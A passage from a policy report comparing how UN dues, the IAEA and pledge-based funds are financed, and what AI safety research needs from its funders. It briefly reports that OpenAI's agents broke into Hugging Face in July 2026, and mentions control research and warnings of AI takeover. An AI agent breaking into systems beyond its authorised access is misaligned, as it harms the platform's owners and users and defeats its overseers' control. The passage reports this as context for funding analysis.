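| 2024 | 760 | 103% |
| 2025 | 1,568 | 77% |

Over all seven years, members paid about 95% of what the UN billed. Years of low payments often preceded years of high ones, because governments that paid late still paid. But in 2025 the United States paid nothing towards the regular budget, and unpaid dues more than doubled in twelve months.

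Many other members are late, but for much smaller sums. By 1 December 2025, 145 of the 193 members had paid in full (Mishra, 2025, *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen*). In 2026, only 55 paid within the 30 days the rules allow. In May of that year, the United Nations told the Assembly's budget committee that members owed US$2.8 billion. Of this, the United States owed US$2.04 billion, China US$429 million and Japan US$152 million.

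By the end of September the total owed had dropped to US$1.46 billion, according to India's representative, quoted in The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). The United States owed about 90% of it. The other members together owed roughly US$150 million, so China must have paid most of its bill over the summer.

Some American lateness predates the current dispute. The United States has paid some of its dues about a year late since the Reagan administration withheld money in the 1980s, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service briefing, *United Nations Issues: U.S. Funding to the U.N. System*. Its fiscal year also starts in October, nine months after the UN's bills go out. Other members could plan around predictably late payments, but they had more trouble when the United States stopped paying altogether.

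### The liquidity crisis of 2025 and 2026

UN officials said that by October 2025 the organisation had borrowed all the money in its working capital fund, the reserve meant to cover late payments. The UN was spending at only 83% of its approved budget. According to UN records, delegates from Southeast Asia warned of "a real risk of bankruptcy going into 2027". In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to members that the organisation faced "imminent financial collapse".

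One of the UN's own accounting rules made matters worse. When the UN spent less than its budget, it had to credit the difference to members against later bills, even if it had underspent only because they hadn't paid. Take a budget of 100 and suppose that members always pay 80% of their bills:

1. In the first period the UN collects 80 and spends 80. The rule treats the missing 20 as a saving.
2. It deducts 20 from the next bills, so it asks for 80 and collects 64.
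3. The missing 36 becomes a credit in turn, so it asks for 64 and collects about 51.

The real process was slower, since the credits took time to reach the bills and some debtors eventually paid. But the UN still faced returning about US$1.5 billion within a year. In mid-2026 the budget committee agreed to a four-year trial to replace the old practice, which Japan's delegate called "Kafkaesque". Under the trial, the UN returns unspent money only when it has received it. That cut the expected refund to about US$320 million, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* (2026).

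Members also cut the 2026 budget by US$270 million, or about 7%, from the previous year's total, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The UN abolished some 2,900 posts. In October Guterres proposed a further cut of 1.2% for 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

*The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary published by the think tank Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that such savings don't solve the real problem, because reducing a member's bill does not make it pay. The figures support this, since American arrears to the regular budget at the end of September were almost five times the saving. Ronny Patz, who studies UN finance, told Reuters before the September payment that even with the American money the UN would get through the year on "zero reserves".

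### A smaller, technical body

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its members have paid for this mainly through dues since its treaty took effect in 1957. The dues follow a version of the UN scale, with a discount for poorer countries on inspection costs. Members that owe two years' dues can lose their vote, as at the UN. A 35-member board, with seats reserved for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, prepares the budget, so the main payers have more control over spending than they do at the UN.

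Dues have kept inspectors at work through more than six decades of changing governments, but they did not grow as fast as the workload. From the mid-1980s until 2003, members let the regular budget grow only with inflation, although the agency had more material and more facilities to inspect. It came to rely on extra voluntary money, much of it from the United States, to pay for equipment and some of the inspections.

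The same members also pay into a voluntary fund for technical cooperation, which supports projects such as radiotherapy centres in developing countries. The IAEA sets a target for this fund and suggests a share for each member, using the same scale as for dues. In recent years, payments have usually reached about nine tenths of the target or more. This suggests that a published formula can bring in much of the money that a legal obligation would, but it is weak evidence about larger sums because the target is less than €100 million a year.

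Political disputes can still interrupt payments to the agency. In 1982 the United States suspended its participation and payments after other members rejected Israel's credentials at the annual conference. It returned the following year.

### Dues and pledges on equal terms

The Global Fund usually compares the cash it receives with the pledges from a single round, while the UN's figures combine current dues with unpaid dues from earlier years. To compare them fairly, the next table counts all the cash each received during 2023–2025, whichever year it was for.

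| | UN regular budget | Global Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received in 2023–2025, as a share of the sum due or pledged for those years | 87% of bills | 86% of announced pledges, or 98% of adjusted pledges |
| Variation in yearly cash (standard deviation as a share of the average) | about 12% | about 7% |
| Latest change in the total that members owe or donors pledge | −7% | −19% |

The first row shows no clear advantage for dues. The announced pledge total is more comparable to a bill than the adjusted total is, and on that basis the UN and the Global Fund collected almost the same share. The UN did better three years earlier, in 2020–2022, when it collected about 104% of its bills as members paid off old debts. The Global Fund eventually received 99% of its adjusted pledges for the same years.

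Lateness is harder to compare because the due dates differ so much. UN dues are payable early in the year. By the end of September 2025, about eight months after the due date, members had paid only 66.2% of their dues, according to IISD. A Global Fund donor can spread its payments over three years without being late.

The UN's cash was also less steady from year to year, although fixed annual bills should make it steadier. One large member can cause most of the variation by skipping a year and then paying part of its debt. These figures cover only three years, including the worst non-payment in the UN's history.

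Assessed contributions look better in the last row. Before 2026, the UN's regular budget had not fallen by more than about 3% in any year since it became an annual budget in 2020. The Global Fund's donors can cut their pledges by a fifth just by announcing smaller numbers, whereas a UN member that wants to pay less has to get the assessment scale changed, persuade other members to shrink the whole budget, or fail to pay what it owes. However, the UN still depends on members actually paying. In 2025 its approved budget rose by almost 4%, but it could not spend much of it.

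### Why governments keep dues small

Few governments will give other states a large claim on their taxes, so assessed budgets tend to be modest. The UN's regular budget is less than a tenth of the US State Department's. WHO's dues for 2026–2027 will come to about US$690 million a year if every member pays. Gavi's latest round provides more than twice as much per year, and the Global Fund's about six times as much.

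Large payers also dislike having the same vote as countries that pay the minimum. In 1985 the US Congress ordered a cut in American dues to the UN unless members gained votes on the budget in proportion to what they paid. The General Assembly did not adopt weighted voting, but a year later it agreed to aim for consensus on budgets, which gave the largest payers an informal veto. In 1999 Congress used the country's arrears as leverage, offering US$926 million towards them if the UN met a list of conditions that included a lower American share. The Assembly then reduced the ceiling on any one member's share from 25% to 22%, and the media owner Ted Turner gave about US$34 million to help other members through the first year of the change.

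Critics of dues regard this leverage as healthy, because they think officials have little reason to improve an agency whose income is guaranteed. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, has long argued for replacing assessed contributions with voluntary ones, so that governments pay for the programmes they think work. Brett Schaefer, a policy analyst who spent many years at the conservative Heritage Foundation, has made similar arguments.

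Bolton is partly right. The Global Fund overhauled its controls after donors suspended payments in 2011, and the UN began its cost-cutting drive only when cash ran short. But under his system each donor would choose separately what to fund, so work that brings donors little credit, such as auditing or keeping laboratories ready between epidemics, would have to compete with projects that ministers can announce. WHO already has this problem with the voluntary part of its budget. The American record also casts doubt on whether donors use such leverage mainly to improve efficiency, since the administration attached contested scientific demands to its money for Gavi as well.

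A new system of dues also takes years to create. President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 after more than a decade of negotiation, but the organisation that enforces it could not bill members until the treaty came into force in April 1997. The Global Fund, which needed no treaty, opened in January 2002, less than a year after Kofi Annan called for it. Adding a task to an organisation that already collects dues would be quicker, but the new task would have to compete with existing ones for a budget that rarely grows.

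Finally, a state that withdraws from a treaty body stops owing new dues, whereas donors to IFFIm, Gavi's bond facility, still owe their signed payments even if their view of Gavi changes. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 2011 because American law forbade further payment once UNESCO had admitted Palestine as a member. The United States lost its vote in 2013, left at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023, promising to pay more than US$600 million in arrears. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again.

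## Who pays for AI safety research, and what does it need from its funders?

Philanthropies probably pay for most of the AI safety research done outside AI companies, and governments spend much less. Philanthropies expected to give about US$1.8 billion in 2026, roughly what Gavi raises in an average year, with more than half coming from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. AI companies employ many of the field's researchers but rarely publish what they spend on them.

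AI safety researchers try to make AI systems reliable, keep them under human control and make them hard to misuse. Alignment researchers look for ways to train a system to do what people intend. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out how it reaches its answers. Evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks. Control researchers design safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get around them. Some of this work is pure theory, but most of it needs powerful computers and access to recent models.

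### Company teams

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers have their own safety teams, which can study models that nobody outside the company has seen. The developers' spending on safety is hard to estimate, partly because the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

Grant totals leave out most of this work. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that interpretability had received about US$1 million in grants, but 37 times the scientific attention expected for that amount. The most likely explanation is that companies do much of this research with their own staff.

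Companies can also break multi-year promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received its promised share and that the company repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

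### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. Congress allowed it up to US$10 million in fiscal year 2024. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years.

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, the closest thing to an international fund for safety research. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Its backers include the Canadian institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud-computing business and Anthropic. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

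By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, and the American trade news site GovCon Exec reported that a second round would open in the summer. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists applications as closed and calls a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher whose first grant was ending could not have relied on a second round.

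Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government institutes also struggle to keep their staff. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. He now leads Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient has given Resolution US$160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's fund.

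*A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Philanthropic funding has since grown so quickly that it is probably the larger source again.

### Philanthropies and pooled funds

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, lists the main philanthropic funders.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 (US$ million) | Expected in 2026 (US$ million) |
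|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 30 |
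| Lightcone Commons | New pooled fund | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | Open platform for small grants | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that began making grants in 2026 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **541** | **1,780** |

Many of these figures are guesses. The bulletin estimates Longview's 2026 total by doubling its giving in the first half of the year. It bases its estimate for the OpenAI Foundation on the US$130 million the foundation had already granted and its plan to give US$1 billion to all causes. The bulletin also counts some money twice because the funds give to one another. For 2025, it credits Coefficient Giving with US$400 million, while the funder's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports US$351 million for technical safety, security and building the field.

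The totals also mix spending with commitments. Coefficient reports the money it commits, and one commitment can pay for several years of work. It has recommended more than US$70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control, and US$68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient counts each grant in full when it commits the money, the field will spend less in 2026 than the table shows.

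Funding has still grown very fast. Coefficient committed US$352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between US$10 million and US$50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Even the upper figure is less than a thirtieth of the 2026 total, though the two estimates cover different kinds of work.

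AI safety funding is so concentrated that it is equivalent to having fewer than three equal donors, compared with about six for the Global Fund's latest round and ten for the UN's regular budget. The *AI safety funder bulletin* adds that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders have been in the field for a long time, so public interest in AI has not yet brought in many new ones. Coefficient is trying to attract other donors, but if Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds, it would still affect the whole field.

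### Money that depends on AI shares

Much new philanthropic money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic would have about US$370 billion to give away. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, all causes together would receive US$37 billion a year.

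TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that this money would make AI safety research dependent on the market value of the companies it studies. If those companies' shares lost 30% of their value, Ransohoff's US$37 billion would fall to US$26 billion. TNW expects the need for scrutiny to be greater in a slump, but it could be smaller, since companies short of money might train fewer powerful models.

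Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They fell below the offer price within a week, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). A charity whose donor holds such shares cannot easily plan its next three years based on their value.

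### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already lost a major funder that depended on one volatile business. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It planned to give at least US$100 million that year, and possibly up to US$1 billion, to AI safety and other long-term causes. By September it had committed about US$160 million.

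FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX's bankruptcy administrators could also try to recover money that charities had already received, in order to repay the exchange's customers.

Some grantees stopped spending FTX money they already held, in case they had to return it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, decided to give back its US$1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity that housed several projects in the field, later paid about US$26.8 million to settle with the administrators. Other grantees applied for emergency support to Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called.

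Open Philanthropy invited those applications but paused most new commitments in its long-term programmes while it reconsidered how much it could afford. Other funders partly filled the gap, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*. Having more than one large funder therefore helped, but the remaining one had to become more selective when the most people needed money.

### Salaries, computers and access

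Safety organisations compete for staff with AI companies, which pay some of the highest salaries in any industry. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to budget for higher pay. Job security also matters, because a researcher on a two-year grant may start looking for another job after eighteen months. A student starting a doctorate needs about five years of support before leading any research.

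A five-year budget for computing power could turn out to be far too large or far too small. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, an experiment that costs US$1 million today would cost US$100,000 in two years and about US$3,000 in five. But safety researchers often need to study the newest models, and each generation may need more computing power than the last.

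Some funders give computing power directly. The Alignment Project includes £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Credits save researchers money but tie them to one supplier and cannot cover salaries.

**Access to models** depends on the companies' consent, so a fund could have plenty of money and still be unable to do the research. Ho and colleagues explain that researchers can do some evaluations by sending questions to a model over the internet. Interpretability research requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, although an older model may be good enough. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold the weights, since anyone who copies them has the product, and a safety reason, since a thief could misuse the model.

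### Independence and speed

An organisation that investigates AI companies is less credible if those companies can end its funding. The research group FAR.AI has raised more than US$30 million from several funders, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents this variety as a way to stay independent. The Alignment Project pools its money under AISI's leadership, which puts some distance between companies and researchers, but OpenAI and Anthropic still gain some influence over the fund's future by contributing to it.

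Researchers sometimes need to act within days. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and the evaluation group METR. TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

Redwood could respond quickly because it already had the staff. Coefficient had given it US$36.6 million eight months earlier. An emergency fund set up after the break-in could have paid for the investigators' time, but it would have been too late to train them.

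New projects benefit from quick decisions as well. Coefficient approved US$10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. It has cut steps from its process, so a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Having fewer checks makes mistakes more likely and would be hard to defend to a parliament or an auditor, but a private foundation can accept that risk.

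### Work that takes months and work that takes ten years

The times in this table are rough estimates, and AI tools could shorten several of them.

| Work | Time needed | Main threat to it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating an incident | Days to weeks | No trained team is free |
| Testing a new model before release | Weeks to months | The company gives access too late |
| Experiments on current models | Six months to two years | Staff leave, or computing costs rise |
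| Public data on AI progress | Continuous | A funding gap breaks the series |
| Training people to lead research teams | Five to ten years | Support ends before they finish |
| Mathematical theory of alignment | Ten years or more | Funders lose patience with slow results |
| Checking whether safety methods still work on later generations of models | Ten years | The team that knows the earlier results breaks up |

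The longer projects often support the shorter ones. An evaluator can test a model in a month only if someone has spent years developing good tests, and those tests need updating as models improve. A fund that paid only for urgent work would eventually run out of people able to do it.

Grants usually end before the longest projects do. Redwood's latest grant lasts two years, and Epoch AI's lasts three, about as long as a Global Fund cycle. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and new projects, gives between US$5,000 and US$200,000 per grant. Frequent renewal lets funders drop failing work, which is valuable in a field where nobody yet knows which methods will succeed.

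### How soon is the money needed?

Some people in the field think most of the danger could arrive within one funding cycle. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia reported the remark that month in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*.

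*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

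A replenishment is slow by comparison. About 22 months will pass between the launch of the Global Fund's Eighth Replenishment and the first spending by countries. At METR's rate, time horizons would double six times in that period, growing more than sixtyfold. Ten doublings over a three-year cycle would multiply them by about a thousand, from 27 hours to roughly 14 years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, because few trends last that long and METR's tasks are mostly software problems. But a fund that fixed its research plan at the start of the cycle would probably have to rewrite it.

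Coefficient favours paying early, even if the danger is further away, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It therefore values money received today more than money that arrives in two years. It also expects a wave of new donations and wants the field to be able to use them well.

Other forecasts suggest a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster chose 2047. Those dates are seven or eight Global Fund cycles away.

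The forecasts are compatible with METR's data because they concern a much broader milestone. An AI system could be dangerous at hacking long before it was better than most lawyers, teachers and managers. Recent results give some reason to discount the later dates. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. These were short-term predictions, so the results are weaker evidence about 2047.

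If the danger is decades away, giving too much money too soon has drawbacks. Organisations may hire people faster than they can train them, then dismiss them when donors move on. Early grants may also fund methods that do not work on later systems, and buy computing power that would soon have been cheaper. Coefficient says its growth is limited mainly by staff time, which suggests extra money cannot always speed up the work.

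One team at Coefficient focuses on what to do if AI transforms society within a few years, while the others spread their grants across different timescales. Coefficient considers most of its work worth doing even if progress is slow.

### Proposals for international funding

None of the main international proposals since 2023 specifies regular replenishments or assessed contributions for AI safety research. Most include little detail about funding, and the most detailed financial plan is for something other than AI safety research.

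Ho and colleagues proposed four kinds of international institution. They use Gavi and the Global Fund as models for one of these, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would give poorer countries access to advanced AI. They draw on Gavi's bulk buying and its incentives for manufacturers, but do not discuss its pledging rounds.

Ho and colleagues propose a separate "AI Safety Project" for safety research, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN and the international fusion project ITER. It would bring leading researchers together and provide computing power, engineers and access to models. They argue that safety is a public good, so it may be underfunded unless many parties contribute, but they give no budget, timetable or formula for dividing the cost. They also do not say whether members would pay shares based on national income, as CERN's do, or contribute mostly equipment, as ITER's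 partners do.

A joint project could also lead companies to do less safety research of their own, a risk that *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns of even though it supports sharing the cost. Moving researchers into an international laboratory could separate them from the newest models, an objection that Ho and colleagues raise themselves. Both papers recommend giving company researchers joint or advisory posts.

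A UN (2025) report by Secretary-General António Guterres proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial US$1 billion to US$3 billion. The fund would help countries with almost no AI industry acquire basic computing power, data, skills and a national strategy within two to four years. Safety research is not among its purposes.

The money would come from voluntary contributions, mainly from governments and philanthropies. Technology companies could also donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising US$1 billion this way would require US$10 trillion of such transactions at the lower rate or US$2 trillion at the higher one.

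The report recommends paying for results, as the Global Fund does, and suggests "AI development bonds" modelled on those of IFFIm, Gavi's bond facility. The proposed fund could be temporary, closing once it had met its goals, and the report does not propose a replenishment cycle. In November 2026 the fund was still only a proposal, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December.

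**The UN's scientific panel.** The UN has a panel of 40 experts that assesses AI research but does not fund it. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* quotes the founding resolution, in which the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions. The Assembly may reconsider this arrangement in the session that opens in September 2027, before the experts' three-year terms end.

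The UN was short of cash when its scientific panel on AI began. In the UN's *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a reporter asked Guterres how an organisation with no money would support the panel. He replied that there would be many ways to find funding, and that member states were obliged to pay their dues.

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, have since given the panel support. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel has not published the amounts or any conditions. They recommend pooled or ring-fenced money so that no government's gift is linked to a particular finding. They found no evidence that donors had influenced the panel.

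The vote on the panel's members suggests that funding safety research through UN dues would be hard. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Philippine news site Inquirer reported. The United States is the UN's largest contributor, and Ho and colleagues had expected it to help lead an international safety project.

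In November 2026, Guterres called at a summit in Barbados for talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks, but he announced no money for it. The framework would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot afford these measures. Two months earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were considering their own shared safety body, according to *AI Labs Weigh Safety Body; SoftBank Borrows $12B for OpenAI* (Robinson, 2026). A company-funded body could start sooner than a treaty organisation, but it would need other funders before it could investigate the companies independently.

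## How would each way of paying work for a ten-year AI safety programme?

The example below is a ten-year programme that plans to spend US$100 million a year. If it relies on three-year replenishments, it needs a reserve of about US$25 million to avoid dismissing staff after one bad round. Assessed dues or binding pledges would let it keep the same staff without a reserve, but only if governments had agreed to them before the programme began. The example is illustrative, and its results depend heavily on a few assumptions.

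### An illustration: US$100 million a year for ten years

Suppose the programme commits US$70 million of each year's US$100 million budget in advance to salaries and long computing contracts. The other US$30 million pays for things it can postpone, such as extra experiments and grants to outside researchers. The programme would have to dismiss people or break contracts only if it had less than US$70 million to spend in a year.

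| Way of paying | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Replenishments | Donors pledge US$300 million every three years and pay 76% of it in equal yearly parts. The rest never arrives. The third round is 19% smaller. |
| Assessed dues | Members owe US$100 million a year. A member that owes 22% pays nothing in years 4 and 5, then leaves. The others pay in full but do not take over its share. |
| Binding pledges | Donors sign for US$100 million a year and pay all of it. The programme borrows US$100 million in year 1 at 4% interest and repays it in ten equal yearly parts. |
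| Small core plus voluntary money | Members owe US$30 million a year and donors pledge US$210 million every three years. The dues and the pledges suffer the same losses as in the first two rows. |

The 76% and 19% come from the Global Fund's last two rounds. Equal yearly payments are a simplification, but a reasonable one. Aidspan reported that donors had paid nearly 60% of their signed contributions to the Seventh Replenishment after two of its three years.

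Repaying the loan costs US$12.3 million a year (100 × 0.04 ÷ (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰)). The next table shows what the programme could spend, after loan repayments and before inflation.

| US$ million | Replenishments | Dues | Binding pledges | Core plus voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 187.7 | 83.2 |
| Years 2–3, each | 76.0 | 100.0 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Years 4–6, each | 76.0 | 78.0 | 87.7 | 76.6 |
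| Years 7–9, each | 61.6 | 78.0 | 87.7 | 66.5 |
| Year 10 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 87.7 | 76.6 |
| **Ten-year total** | **717** | **846** | **977** | **755** |
| **Worst year** | **61.6** | **78.0** | **87.7** | **66.5** |
| **Reserve needed to keep staff** | **25** | **0** | **0** | **11** |

With replenishments, the programme is US$8.4 million short of its committed costs in each of years 7 to 9. It could cover this by saving US$4.2 million a year during the first six years, but that would leave less than US$2 million a year for uncommitted spending. It could also commit only US$61 million a year from the start and hire no more staff than the worst round could fund. Their jobs would then be safe, but the programme would have about an eighth fewer staff.

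Funding the programme through dues protects staff by cutting experiments. After the largest member stops paying, the money for uncommitted work drops from US$30 million to US$8 million a year and stays there.

Borrowing costs the programme US$23 million in interest but gives it an unusually large first-year budget, which would help if it wanted to build a computing cluster or train many people at once. A programme with steady costs would do better to sign the pledges and not borrow.

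### How far the assumptions matter

The comparison is biased against replenishments, because it deducts 24% from every round but assumes that all but one of the members pay their dues in full. An established fund also collects late payments from earlier rounds. Including these, the Global Fund received about 86% of announced pledges in 2023–2025. Inflation can also reduce the real value of dues, since governments can freeze them for a decade, as WHO's members did.

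| Reserve needed to keep staff (US$ million) | Replenishments | Dues | Binding pledges | Core plus voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 25 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Receipts are 86% of pledges instead of 76% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Committed costs rise 3% a year and income does not | 97 | 42 | 5 | 80 |

Late payments from earlier rounds nearly remove the need for a reserve, so the case against replenishments on these numbers is weaker than it appears from the first table. But a new fund would have no earlier rounds to collect from and would be most exposed to shortfalls at the beginning.

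Inflation changes the conclusion about dues, because at 3% a year committed costs reach US$91 million by year 10 and a fixed bill no longer covers them. A long agreement therefore needs a clause that raises payments with costs. A fund that relies on replenishments can ask for more at every round, an advantage the table leaves out. The Global Fund's pledges roughly kept up with inflation for four rounds before the latest fall.

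The size of the largest payer also matters. With 70% of the budget committed, the remaining dues can cover the staff if the member that leaves owes no more than 30%. If it owed 40% and left after year 3, the programme would need a reserve of US$70 million.

Donors can still default on binding pledges. If a donor providing 22% defaulted from year 4, the programme would have US$65.7 million a year and need a reserve of about US$30 million. That would be worse than losing the same share of dues, because the programme would still have to repay its loan. Governments might also pledge less if their pledges were binding. If they pledged US$80 million a year, the programme could keep its staff only if it did not take the loan.

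### When research money stops

The best evidence on funding gaps comes from American biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funds many university laboratories through R01 grants, which usually last four or five years. Laboratories can then apply to renew these grants, but the new money sometimes arrives late even when the NIH approves the renewal.

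Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied grants that the NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018. More than a fifth had a funding gap of over 30 days. The researchers used tax records to follow the people these grants had paid, and compared laboratories that had a gap with those that did not, before and after the renewal date.

In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap made people 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. About half of those people seem to have left the country. Those who stayed in American jobs earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were hurt most, while professors mostly kept their posts. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, so the harm seems to come early.

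People in laboratories with several R01s showed no effect. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) explains this by showing that laboratories with several grants kept spending at a steady rate, while those with one grant cut their spending by 52% over the 16 months around a gap, and by 96% in the worst month. The study's estimates were too imprecise to establish whether gaps reduced publications.

For an AI safety programme, this favours having several funders and a reserve that it can use within weeks. The findings do not transfer exactly, because a laboratory that loses its only grant faces a much sharper drop in funding than the 12% shortfall in the example. AI safety researchers can also find well-paid work at AI companies, so a funding gap might do less harm to them than to the public research they leave behind.

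*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) studied a case closer to the loss of a dominant funder. The US Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of American university research until 1970, but by the mid-1970s it had cut this funding by nearly two thirds. The paper found that the numbers of university scientists and new PhDs declined afterwards, as did research output. Young scientists whom the department had funded were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry.

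Private money can replace part of a public cut, but it can change what researchers produce. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues) used records from 22 American universities to examine temporary cuts of at least 40% to federal funding in narrow fields. Affected researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more influential. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that already had some. The researchers also became more likely to patent their work, often with a company as the owner. In AI safety, the replacement money could come from the companies that the researchers study.

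Restoring a cancelled grant does not always repair the damage. Between February and August 2025, the NIH ended grants for 383 of the 11,008 clinical trials it was funding (Axios, *NIH cuts impacted 74,000 clinical trial patients*, 2025). Courts later reversed many of the cancellations, but an interruption can ruin a trial permanently, according to *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health*. In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees, cited in Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026), 35% had recovered all their lost funding and 27% had recovered none.

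Young scientists also reacted to the risk of future cuts. *Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine shortly after the changes began. Barely half expected to stay in academic research, down 22 percentage points from the share who said they had expected to six months earlier. These are intentions, and some of those who did not expect to stay will do so.

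### Do longer grants produce better research?

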